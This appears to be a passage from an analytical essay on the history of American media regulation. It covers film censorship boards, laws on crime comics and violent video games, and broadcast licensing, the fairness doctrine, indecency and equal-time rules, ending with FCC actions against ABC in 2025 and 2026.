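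However, the odd form of the bill weakens the case that support for censorship had collapsed. Warner thinks the sponsors probably hid the repeal because it could not have passed on its own, since most segments of the public still favoured censorship. In 1955 the chairman of the board warned that repeal would put box-office dollars above the morals of the young, an argument that many voters accepted. A second attempt at repeal failed in 1957.

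Legislators in other states were evidently still interested in film censorship. In the same month as the Kansas repeal, a Connecticut legislative committee held a hearing on a bill to create an advisory review board. New York amended its licensing law in 1954 to define its terms more precisely, and the Supreme Court ruled against the amended version in 1959. Pennsylvania's legislature set up a new board three years after the state's highest court had ended the old one.

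The dormant city ordinances are evidence against that explanation, as is the fact that no state without a board established a lasting one after 1922. Hollywood's Production Code, which the industry enforced from 1934, may have made official censors seem less necessary by removing much of what they would have cut. The ratings system began in November 1968, too late to explain much of the decline of official censorship.

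A subtler version of the objection is that the rulings and the loss of support had a common cause. Friedman argues that censorship rested on a belief that ordinary filmgoers could not handle what educated people could, and that this belief faded from American culture in the second half of the twentieth century. Judges would have given it up along with everyone else. This plausibly explains why the Supreme Court changed its mind, but it does not explain the timing of the closures very well. New York, Kansas and Virginia kept their boards for more than a decade after *Burstyn*, and all three boards closed within about three years of *Freedman*.

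Comparing Kansas with Maryland best separates the effect of *Freedman* from that of political support. Both states' statutes had the same defects, and both legislatures were free to correct them. Maryland did, and its board lasted another sixteen years, while Kansas let its board close. The ruling forced both states to choose, and political support probably determined what each chose. Without the ruling, Kansas legislators would have had to vote openly for repeal to end the board, which they had avoided in 1955 and refused to do in 1957. After it, they only had to leave the board out of the budget.

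## Vagueness and proof of harm in laws on comics and video games

Courts struck down film boards mostly because of their procedures. Challengers could not attack laws against violent comics and video games the same way, because those laws let publishers release what they liked and punished sellers afterwards, usually for selling to a minor. Challengers won on two other grounds: sellers could not tell what the law banned, and governments could not show that the banned material did harm.

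### Crime magazines in New York

In 1884 New York banned selling minors publications made up mainly of crime news or "stories of deeds of bloodshed, lust or crime". Three years later the legislature extended the ban to buyers of any age. In the 1940s the state convicted a New York City bookdealer under this law for stocking magazines such as *Headquarters Detective*.

Read literally, the law covered detective novels and accounts of battles. New York's highest court tried to save the law by interpreting it to cover only collections of bloody or lustful stories "so massed as to become vehicles for inciting violent and depraved crimes".

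In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction after hearing argument three times. Justice Stanley Reed did not believe an honest distributor could apply the test. "Massed" had no settled meaning in law, and the state did not have to prove that the seller intended any crime. A collection of war stories might break the law if a jury thought it would push some readers towards violence, and the seller would find out only at trial.

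Reed accepted that words like "obscene" and "lewd" also have unclear limits, but criminal courts had used them for so long that people broadly understood them. He cited the subsection just before the one he struck down, which banned obscene and lewd publications, as an example of acceptable drafting.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, in a dissent that two others joined, argued that a legislature must sometimes accept vagueness to have a law at all. He thought legislators were better placed than judges to choose between the risk that publishers would evade an exact law and the risk that nobody could tell what a general one banned. He also listed twenty states whose laws, most of them more than sixty years old, the ruling would invalidate.

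Those laws stayed on the books for a long time, but Reed observed that they had lain dormant for decades, and Frankfurter admitted that he had no reliable figures on enforcement. After filing his dissent, he learned that Connecticut had repealed its law in 1935. The ruling probably changed little in most of the twenty states, and its main effect was on laws passed later.

### Bugs Bunny as a crime comic

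The *Winters* decision came out in March 1948, the year local governments began banning the sale of crime comics to minors. According to the teaching site History Matters, many states debated but did not adopt bills on comics over the next few years, partly because of the ruling. New York's legislature did pass a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional under *Winters*.

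Los Angeles County tried to write a more exact rule. Its ordinance made it a crime to sell or circulate a "crime comic book" to anyone under 18, with a penalty of up to six months in jail, a $500 fine or both. The definition covered any publication that set out "an account of crime" in five or more drawings or photographs in sequence, with words attached. It listed the crimes, from arson to train-wrecking, and included acts by animals and imaginary beings that would be crimes if a human did them.

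The California Supreme Court's decision in *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (1959) shows how little this precision helped. The law did not define "account", so a seller could not know whether the five-drawing rule applied to a book with two panels of murder and the rest detective work, or to a story that opened after the crime with a policeman describing the evidence. Taken literally, the rule about animals would have made a shark biting off someone's arm a crime story.

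The ordinance was also too broad, even where its meaning was clear. It covered a comic in which Bugs Bunny steals diamonds and an illustrated *Treasure Island*. Because the county did not have to prove intent, a dealer who glanced at the cover of a Bugs Bunny comic and reasonably assumed it was harmless could still be guilty. To be safe, he had to read every page of every title or stop selling comics.

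Some of the material that worried parents most remained legal. The ordinance exempted true stories, so a gruesome account of the bank robber John Dillinger was lawful. It also exempted newspapers, so a strip that was legal in the morning paper became illegal when reprinted as a comic book. The court held that these exemptions had nothing to do with protecting children and denied comic dealers the equal protection of the laws.

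Frankfurter had predicted roughly this difficulty. New York's law was too vague because it described a story's effect on readers. Los Angeles County's law described the contents instead, but it covered harmless books and missed harmful ones. The judges suggested a possible middle course, a law aimed at the manner of depiction, such as brutality, gore or the glorifying of criminals. But such a law would still have had to meet their other objection, about evidence.

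The county's supervisors had declared in the ordinance that crime comics created a "clear and present danger" of juvenile crime, using the words of the test that courts then applied to decide when a government could suppress speech. The California judges examined the evidence themselves rather than accept the declaration, and found no close causal link between delinquency and crime comics in general.

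### Wertham's cases

The best-known proponent of that link was Fredric Wertham, a respected psychiatrist. Allen (2010), writing for the Library of Congress, notes that Wertham founded a clinic in Harlem for poor black patients, and that lawyers used his research on the harm of segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. His 1954 book, *Seduction of the Innocent*, argued that crime comics tempted even normal children into crime and taught them how to commit it. He also condemned Superman, usually treated as an exception, for letting children enjoy watching other people being punished.

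Wertham's evidence consisted mainly of stories and quotations from children he and his colleagues had treated. He said he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with non-delinquents, but he published no statistics and did not describe the comparison groups. Professor Frederic Thrasher had already criticized this approach in 1949, arguing that Wertham relied on a selection of extreme cases and that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that comics did or did not contribute to delinquency.

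The Library of Congress acquired Wertham's papers in 1987, but most researchers could not use them until 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, then compared the case notes with the published book. Tilley (2012), in *Seducing the Innocent*, reported that he had altered and misreported what the children told him. The Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* summarises several of her examples:

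- Wertham presented a 13-year-old who had sexually abused another boy as a special devotee of Batman. The notes show that the boy preferred Superman, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and that the other boy had previously assaulted him.
- Carlisle, a 15-year-old in counselling for truancy and theft, became five different boys in the book, aged 13 to 15 and speaking in different settings. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films.
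- He attributed the truancy of Dorothy, who was 13, to comics. He did not mention her reading disability, her gang membership or her running away from home, and he had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient.

The first example concerns a boy's motives, so it is partly a matter of interpretation. The second is worse, because it made one boy's testimony look like a pattern. Tilley's findings mean that no one should rely on the book's cases, although they don't show that comics were harmless. The findings also came far too late to affect any law. The California judges didn't know about the alterations when they ruled in 1959, but the gaps Thrasher had pointed out ten years earlier were enough to decide the case.

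### What the senators concluded

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comics in New York in April and June 1954, and Wertham testified. The subcommittee estimated that publishers were printing more than 30 million crime and horror comics a month, about a fifth of all comic books.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), the subcommittee's interim report, is more cautious than the hearings' reputation suggests. The senators proposed no censorship. They found that most experts did not think reading comics caused emotional problems in children, though heavy reading could be a symptom of them. They thought it more plausible that crime comics encouraged children already inclined to delinquency and taught some of them criminal techniques. There was "substantial, although not unanimous" agreement that such harm might occur.

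The senators were less careful in their introduction, where they treated it as hardly open to question that the mass media as a whole were a significant factor in delinquency. Yet their chapter on the evidence called for large studies that would follow the same children for several years, which nobody had done.

Without waiting for that research, they urged publishers to drop everything that might harm children, whether or not anyone could prove that it did, and warned that the government would find other means if the industry failed. By then, publishers had adopted the Comics Code, which they enforced themselves. The industry could act on a mere possibility of harm, but a legislature that did the same would have had to defend its evidence in court, as Los Angeles County found four years later.

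### The game laws

The town ordinances of the early 1980s mostly regulated video games as machines. By 2000 legislators were objecting to the games' violence, which made the new laws content-based and exposed them to strict scrutiny. Indianapolis passed the first of these laws, which limited children's access to violent arcade games.

Indianapolis argued that video games differ from books because the player takes part in the violence. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick* (2001). Judge Richard Posner wrote that all good literature is interactive because it draws readers into the story and makes them judge the characters and share their feelings. He also found the city's psychological studies inadequate. In 2003, another appeals court ruled against St. Louis County over a similar ordinance.

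State legislatures passed similar laws anyway. The seven cases below are those the Supreme Court later listed as rejecting the research on violent games.

| Place | Law passed | Court first blocked it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | 2000 | 2001 | The appeals court had overruled a trial judge who sided with the city |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 2000 | 2003 | The appeals court had overruled a trial judge who sided with the county |
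| Illinois | 2005 | 2005 | Appeals court agreed in 2006 |
| Michigan | 2005 | 2005 | Trial court made its order permanent in 2006 |
| California | 2005 | 2005 | Permanent order in 2007, upheld in 2009 and by the Supreme Court in 2011 |
| Louisiana | 2006 | 2006 | Trial court's ruling stood |
| Minnesota | 2006 | 2006 | Appeals court agreed in 2008 |

Federal courts also struck down game laws in Washington State and Oklahoma. Courts ruled against all five state laws in the table in the same calendar year they passed. By contrast, New York's law on crime magazines had stood for 64 years, and the film boards lasted a median of 45 years.

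Most of that difference comes from who sued and when. The New York bookdealer challenged the law only because the state had prosecuted him, and film distributors often thought a single state wasn't worth a lawsuit. The game companies sued through national trade associations, usually before anyone had enforced the law, and could use much the same arguments in each state. Federal civil rights law also generally lets a successful challenger recover its lawyers' fees from the government, which made each case cheaper for the industry and more expensive for the state.

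Why legislators kept passing laws that courts kept blocking is less clear. Some may have believed that their own wording or evidence was better than those behind earlier laws. Blocked laws also did their sponsors little harm, since voters could see that the legislature had acted and it was the state's lawyers who lost in court.

### The studies in *Brown*

California's 2005 law banned the sale or rental of a "violent video game" to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. To count as violent, a game had to let the player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being". It also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", violate community standards for what is suitable for minors, and lack serious value for them. A parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or guardian could still buy such a game for a child.

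In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order against the law by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven. He first rejected the idea that violent speech to children was a category the First Amendment did not protect. He wrote that American legislatures had no tradition of restricting children's access to violent stories, and he cited *Snow White*, in which the wicked queen has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies.

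California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, and it conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that a legislature could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies. Scalia answered that the Court had allowed such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, for a content-neutral rule. Under strict scrutiny the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence is not enough.

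The state relied mainly on Craig Anderson, a psychologist whose experiments compared people who had just played violent games with people who had just played non-violent ones. Scalia objected that nearly all of the research rested on correlation, which cannot show whether violent games make children aggressive or aggressive children choose violent games. He also objected that the effects experiments did find were tiny and far removed from violence. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". In others, players made louder noises for a few minutes afterwards.

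He next discussed effect sizes, the standard measure of how strongly one thing is associated with another. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effect of violent games was about the same as that of television violence. Anderson had also found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, games rated suitable for everyone, and even looking at a picture of a gun.

Even if California was right about the science, it had no good reason to single out games. Its law did not restrict cartoons, and it let an aunt give a child any game, even one the state considered dangerous. Lawyers call such a law underinclusive. Scalia wrote that leaving out the other media was enough by itself to defeat the law.

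The law was also overinclusive as a way to help parents, because not every parent objects to violent games, and the industry's own age ratings already helped those who did. In government tests, 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 could buy a game rated 17 and over in 2004, but only about 20% of under-17s could in 2009. Scalia did not think the state had a compelling interest in closing the remaining gap.

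### Alito and Breyer on uncertainty

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, also voted against the law, but only because it was vague. California had copied its definition from obscenity tests, which first limit a law to a narrow class of explicit sexual material and so warn sellers that what they sell may be illegal. Killing is everywhere in popular entertainment, so the first part of California's definition excluded very little. The rest depended on what a community thinks is suitable for minors, and Alito saw no shared view about violence like the one that long experience had produced about sex. The law also treated a small child and a 17-year-old alike.

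Justice Alito declined to join Scalia on the broader First Amendment question. Games were becoming more realistic and more physically interactive, and he thought that playing one for hours might affect a child quite differently from reading a book. He wanted to leave room for a better-drafted law and worried that people would read the majority opinion as ruling out any regulation without evidence that nobody could realistically obtain.

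Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law. He did not find it vague, because "kill" and "maim" are no harder to understand than "nudity", a word the Court had accepted in an earlier case. He also applied a form of strict scrutiny and thought California's law met it. He considered the restriction modest because it only stopped children from buying alone. He cited experiments, surveys and studies that followed children over time, and he noted that the armed forces train soldiers with video games because games teach effectively.

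Breyer listed research on both sides in two appendices and admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which side was right. He would have deferred to the legislature because the main associations of paediatricians and psychologists had found a risk to children. Scalia concluded from the same admission that a judge who could not tell which studies were right could not find that the state had proved its case.

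This disagreement was about which side should lose when the science is unsettled, so better data would not necessarily have ended it. If the state loses, it can't restrict protected speech until researchers largely agree, whereas a rule that the challenger loses lets a legislature act as soon as respectable experts are worried. Which rule a court picks often decides the case for a new medium, because long-term studies can't exist until people have used the medium for years. The other dissenter, Justice Clarence Thomas, avoided the issue by arguing that the freedom of speech had never included a right to speak to minors without going through their parents.

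### The research since 2011

Later studies have answered one of Scalia's complaints better than the other. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played more violent games were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers controlled for their initial aggression. With the full set of controls, a young person whose violent play was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.08 standard deviations higher on aggression.

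Studies that follow people over time make it less likely that violent games are linked to aggression only because aggressive children choose them, though they cannot rule out every other cause. Not all of the newer work finds a link. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds, using an analysis plan registered in advance. They found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour as reported by the teenagers' carers. In 2015 a task force of the American Psychological Association had concluded that violent games were linked to aggression, but that there was too little evidence to say whether they led to criminal violence.

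A state defending California's law today could make a somewhat stronger case that violent games increase aggression. But it would still have to explain why such a small effect is a compelling problem and why the law covers games but not films or cartoons, so the law would probably still be struck down.

### Why limits on sexual magazines survived

One rule of this general kind did last. New York State law made it an offence to "knowingly" sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy, even though the magazines were not obscene for adults.

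California's legislators had modelled their law on New York's. Both laws applied only to sales to minors and left parents free to buy the material for their children. Both used a three-part test: an unhealthy appeal to minors, offence against adult or community standards, and a lack of value for minors. The Supreme Court upheld New York's law but struck down California's, because only New York's concerned sex.

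Because obscenity was already outside the First Amendment, the Court reasoned that New York had only adjusted its definition for younger readers, which did not require a new exception. Since the material was unprotected when sold to a child, the legislature only had to show that its belief in the harm was not irrational. The justices acknowledged that researchers had neither proved nor disproved a causal link between such magazines and harm to minors, which is close to what Thrasher had written about comics. The Court upheld the law in *Ginsberg* despite that uncertainty, but similar uncertainty led it to strike down the law in *Brown*.

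The same history protected the law from a charge of vagueness. New York had borrowed its terms from the existing obscenity test, and according to Breyer no justice in *Ginsberg* objected that they were unclear. Reed had relied on similar familiarity in 1948, when he left the ban on obscene magazines in place but struck down the ban on massed crime stories in the same statute. The word "knowingly" also gave shopkeepers some protection that comic dealers in Los Angeles County never had.

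Breyer thought the result made no sense, because a state could stop a 13-year-old from buying a photograph of a nude woman but not a game in which he binds, tortures and kills a woman, unless she was also topless. Scalia replied that American law had a long tradition of restricting sexual material for children but none of restricting violent material. His argument does not depend on which does children more harm. It also makes any restriction on a newly recognised danger legally fragile, at least where the danger lies in protected speech, because there is no tradition of regulating it.

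## Licences and the scarcity argument in broadcasting

The Radio Act of 1927 banned indecent language on the air and required stations to treat rival political candidates equally. American stations must still obey both rules, and no other American medium has kept so much of its early regulation. One reason is that the Supreme Court gave broadcasters weaker free-speech rights than publishers. Another is that every station must regularly renew its licence with the agency that enforces the rules.

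### The failure of the first radio law

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, when people used radio mostly for messages between ships and the shore. The Act required anyone who transmitted to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Its drafters did not anticipate stations competing for a public audience. Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, later refused a licence to Intercity Radio, a telegraph company whose signals interfered with others. A federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the Act gave him no discretion to refuse, though the judges assumed he could still choose the wavelength.

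Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, tested that assumption. Its licence allowed its station two hours on the air a week, so it moved to a wavelength that American officials had left for Canada. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that Hoover had no power to stop it, and in July the acting attorney general advised him that he could not assign frequencies, power or hours. Almost 200 new stations started up in the next seven months and used whatever frequencies they liked. Justice Felix Frankfurter later wrote that with everybody on the air, "nobody could be heard."

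The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant or refuse licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A licence lasted three years at most, and applicants had to give up any claim to own their frequency. The FCC took over these powers in 1934. According to the historian John (2025), every major interest with money in radio wanted a regulator, including the stations. Set manufacturers, for example, feared that listeners' receivers would become obsolete if stations kept moving. Film censorship never had this kind of support from the companies it regulated.

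### Renewal as a weapon

The 1927 Act barred the commission from censoring programmes, but judges soon read that ban narrowly. John Brinkley used his Kansas station, KFKB, to sell patent medicines and an infertility operation that implanted goat glands. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930 because of what he broadcast. An appeals court held that this was not censorship, since the commission had judged his past conduct and had not stopped any programme in advance.

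The next case, unlike Brinkley's, was about politics. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his station, KGEF, to accuse officials of corruption. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how he helped to drive out a district attorney, who later went to prison for bribery, and a city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix. When KGEF's licence came up for renewal, Nix represented the complainant and questioned the witnesses. Shuler had to prove that his broadcasts served the public. The commission's examiner recommended renewal because Shuler spoke for only three of the station's 23 hours a week. The commissioners overruled the examiner, complaining among other things that Shuler had caused "political distrust and civic discord", and the courts let the decision stand.

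*Near v. Minnesota*, the 1931 ruling that protected a scandalous newspaper from closure, came between the two appeals and helped neither broadcaster. Samples and Matzko oppose public-interest regulation of the internet and chose cases that suit their argument, but their account also includes stations that survived. Survival depended partly on a station's supporters. WEVD, owned by the Socialist Party, kept its licence after a publisher and the philosopher John Dewey campaigned for it.

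### The scarcity argument, step by step

Two Supreme Court decisions turned this practice into constitutional doctrine. In *National Broadcasting Company v. United States* (1943), the networks challenged FCC rules that limited their control over local stations. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to two, and NBC had to sell its second network, which became ABC. *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) began when a Pennsylvania station aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and the Court unanimously ruled for the FCC.

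Together the two opinions make this argument:

1. Stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, and more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies.
2. The government must therefore decide who may broadcast.
3. Since most people must go without, nobody has a First Amendment right to a licence. The government may pick the applicants who will serve the public best, and only for a limited time.
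4. Licence holders broadcast on behalf of everyone who was left out. The government may make them carry people and views they would rather exclude, although it could not require this of a newspaper.

Frankfurter supplied most of the first three steps of the argument in 1943. He rejected the idea that the FCC was only a traffic policeman, because Congress had also given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Justice Byron White added the fourth step in 1969, when he wrote that the right of viewers and listeners was paramount.

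The economist Ronald Coase had challenged the scarcity argument in 1959. Paper, land and labour are scarce too, he argued, and nobody concludes that the government should choose who publishes. Demand for frequencies exceeded supply because the government gave them away. By the mid-1980s the United States also had more than 10,000 broadcasting stations and only about 1,700 daily newspapers. That count alone does not refute White, whose point was about unmet demand. Coase's objection is stronger, because almost anything will run short at a price of zero.

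Preventing interference does not require officials to judge programmes. In November 1926, before Congress acted, a Chicago court ordered a newer station to keep its signal clear of the *Chicago Tribune*'s, much as a court would protect a landowner from a trespasser. Congress eventually accepted much of this reasoning, and in 1997 it told the FCC to auction most new commercial broadcasting licences, though the government still sets the boundaries of each licence.

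Frankfurter wrote that Congress had not authorised the FCC to select applicants by their political, economic or social views, and that the case would have been wholly different if it had. The decision against Shuler looks hard to reconcile with that limit, and the vagueness of "public interest" makes the limit difficult to enforce.

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), five years after *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. The law's defenders argued that the press had become scarce too, because few cities still had competing papers. The justices did not mention *Red Lion*. AEI's *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule* treats *Tornillo* as the normal rule and broadcasting as the exception.

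The Supreme Court refused to apply the scarcity argument to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997, because neither had the same physical limit as broadcasting. Equal-time rules therefore apply to a network interview when a station transmits it, but not when the network puts it on YouTube. In 1984 the Court had indicated that it might reconsider the doctrine if Congress or the FCC told it that technology had made the doctrine obsolete. The FCC did so in 1987, but the Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, so lower courts must still follow it.

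### The fairness doctrine

The fairness doctrine of 1949 required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. It replaced the stricter Mayflower doctrine of 1941, which had barred stations from taking editorial positions.

The fairness doctrine helped people whom a station had criticised or ignored, including groups with little money. In 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, and stations had to make room for anti-smoking messages. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that people around the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had also used the doctrine, organising complaints against right-wing stations in the hope that the cost of replying would make them drop right-wing programmes.

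Stations could sue and had a motive to, but after *Red Lion* they had little chance of winning a constitutional case. In 1985, however, an FCC led by Reagan appointees concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged coverage, since stations could avoid having to air replies by avoiding controversy. An appeals court ruled in 1986 that Congress had never written the doctrine into statute, so the agency was free to drop it. Congress passed a bill the next year to make it law, but Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August 1987.

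Litigation helped end the fairness doctrine. The FCC had found that Meredith, the owner of a station in Syracuse, New York, ran one-sided advertisements for a nuclear power plant. Meredith appealed, and the court told the agency to consider whether the doctrine was constitutional. The FCC then used the case to end the doctrine.

Some parts of the fairness doctrine lasted longer. The personal attack rule, which had helped Cook, stayed in force until an appeals court ordered the FCC to remove it in 2000. The text of the doctrine stayed in the rulebook until August 2011, when the FCC deleted it along with more than eighty other obsolete media rules. The doctrine was therefore on the books for 62 years and enforced for 38 of them.

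### The indecency rule

At two o'clock one afternoon in October 1973, the New York station WBAI played a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about words that nobody could say on the air. A man who had heard it in his car with his young son complained. The FCC did not fine the station, but it put an order in the station's licence file and warned that it might consider penalties if more complaints arrived.

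In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's indecency order by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that broadcasts come into the home uninvited and that even children too young to read can hear them. He did not rely on scarcity. Critics of the scarcity argument must therefore also answer his to defeat the indecency rule, although cable and phones now reach children just as easily.

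The rule was meant to protect children, so it could not apply all night. Congress tried to confine indecent programmes to the hours after midnight but let some public stations start at 10 p.m. In 1995 an appeals court found that this exception undercut the case for a midnight start, and it set the safe harbour for all stations at 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

The FCC brought no indecency cases between 1978 and 1987, because it read *Pacifica* as covering only the words in Carlin's routine. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at a televised awards ceremony, it announced that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts, including two awards shows on Fox and an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. ABC and its affiliates faced fines of about $1.24 million for the *NYPD Blue* episode.

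Parents' groups had wanted the FCC's tougher indecency policy and could send in complaints by the hundred thousand. The national networks opposed it, and they had the money to sue and several cases to choose from. They won in 2012, but only because the FCC had not given them fair notice of the policy before the programmes aired. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the policy violated the First Amendment. The FCC soon closed more than a million old complaints, but in 2015 it proposed a $325,000 fine against a Virginia station over a brief sexual image in a news report. The indecency ban remains in force, though the FCC seldom enforces it.

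### Equal time for candidates

Under the equal-time rule, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer comparable time to every rival who asks within seven days. The 1927 text had no exceptions. In 1959, after a fringe candidate named Lar Daly demanded time to match news coverage of the mayor of Chicago, the FCC ruled that a newscast could trigger the duty. Within months, Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events.

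The FCC at first read the exemptions narrowly, and Congress had to suspend the rule in 1960 so that John Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate on television, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal Time Rule*. In 1975 the agency found that it had been relying on wording Congress had struck from the bill, and it relaxed its reading. CommLawCenter's *Targeting Candidate Appearances Outside Newscasts, FCC Eliminates Political Equal Opportunities Safe Harbors* (2026) traces the rulings that followed, which exempted interviews on *Donahue* in 1984, *Jerry Springer* in 1994, Howard Stern's show in 2003 and Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* in 2006.

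The rule still applied outside those programmes. Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity* notes that many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films while he was running for office, because his rivals could have claimed free time. Californian stations did the same with Arnold Schwarzenegger's films in 2003.

Challengers with little money gain most from equal time, but members of Congress are candidates too and can use it against their rivals. The exemptions also suit incumbents, who are in the news more often. Stations could have sued, but each new exemption gave them less reason to. Reading the exemptions generously may have protected the statute better than a favourable court ruling would have, because it removed disputes that might have led to a serious challenge.

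### Reviving old powers in 2025 and 2026

Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman of the FCC in January 2025, has used powers that his predecessors mostly left alone, including the news distortion policy. Since 1969 the FCC has held that a station breaches its duty to the public if it deliberately distorts the news, but the agency required evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony from staff, and rarely found a violation. Within a week, Carr reopened three complaints about election coverage by ABC, CBS and NBC that the outgoing chair had just dismissed. The CBS complaint concerned the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. That July the FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias, although the agency had not found that CBS distorted the news.

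In September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and that if companies did not act on Kimmel, the FCC would have more work to do. Nexstar, a station group that needed the agency's approval to buy a competitor, announced that it would stop carrying the show, and ABC suspended it the same day. Kimmel returned within a week. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Carr threatened the licences of stations that aired what he called hoaxes about the war in Iran.

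The FCC needed only a four-page staff notice to tighten its application of the equal time rule. On 21 January 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that its 2006 ruling covered only Leno's programme, which was no longer on the air. It said it had seen no evidence that any current talk show qualified as news, and it encouraged broadcasters to petition for a ruling. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out that the agency had told broadcasters in 2003 that they did not need one. The statute covers radio as well as television, but the FCC addressed the notice only to television stations. Shepardson (2026) reported in *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’* that ABC later accused the FCC of ignoring conservative talk radio.

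The fairness doctrine would be harder to revive than the news distortion policy or equal time for talk shows. The FCC has abolished the doctrine and deleted its text, so it would have to propose a new rule, take public comments and defend the result in court. The news distortion policy was never in the rulebook, so the FCC had nothing to delete, and equal time for talk shows depended on staff rulings that other staff could reinterpret.

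The notice soon changed what viewers saw. In February James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the US Senate, appeared on ABC's daytime talk show *The View*, and the FCC opened an investigation. Skall (2026) notes in *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule* that CBS's *Late Show* cancelled a Talarico appearance at the last minute that month. Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that *The View* then cut back on candidates, although the FCC had not ruled against it. ABC cited a 2002 decision that the show was exempt, but FCC staff told the network to apply again.

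### Compliance without a court victory

The power to take away a licence gives a regulator a far larger threat than any fine. Suppose a station is worth $400 million and its owner thinks one interview adds a 1-in-200 chance of losing the licence. The expected loss is $2 million, more than almost any interview could earn. The owner might cancel the guest even if confident of winning in court. The FCC must also approve station sales, so even a delay in approval hurts the owner.

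The regulator rarely has to carry out a threat against a licence, and when a broadcaster cancels an interview under pressure, there is no order to appeal. The family viewing hour that the networks adopted in 1975 also followed pressure from an FCC chairman rather than a formal rule. Film distributors could take a picture to another state, and game companies could sue before any official had enforced a law against them, but a broadcaster has to return to the same agency for every renewal and merger. The owner of an AI model that needed a renewable licence would be in a similar position.

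Decisions by the agency's staff are also slow to reach the courts. A broadcaster must normally ask the full commission to review a staff order before going to court, and the commissioners can take a long time to act. Challengers to Nexstar's merger, including DIRECTV, asked the D.C. Circuit (2026) to order the FCC to rule on their application.

In April 2026, a day after Trump objected to more of Kimmel's remarks, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply early to renew their licences, though none was due before 2028. The agency was investigating Disney's diversity practices, and it relied on a rule that lets it require early applications when they are essential to an investigation (TV Technology, *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*). It had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review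 of ABC's licenses* (2026). ABC objected in its complaint (2026) that it had thirty days to prepare applications that usually take months.

ABC paid $16 million in December 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Trump that many outside lawyers thought it could win. ABC's parent, Disney, got a new chief executive in March 2026 and sued the FCC in August. According to Shridhar (2026), the government replied in *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that only federal appeals courts may review FCC orders. Carr maintained that the FCC's review was about racial discrimination.

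On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction against the FCC's early review of ABC's licences. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reported that she counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She found that early renewal proceedings "create a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", so ABC did not have to wait until it lost a licence to challenge them. Commander's *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (2026) reported that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the agency a paper tiger whose threats crumble when someone challenges them.

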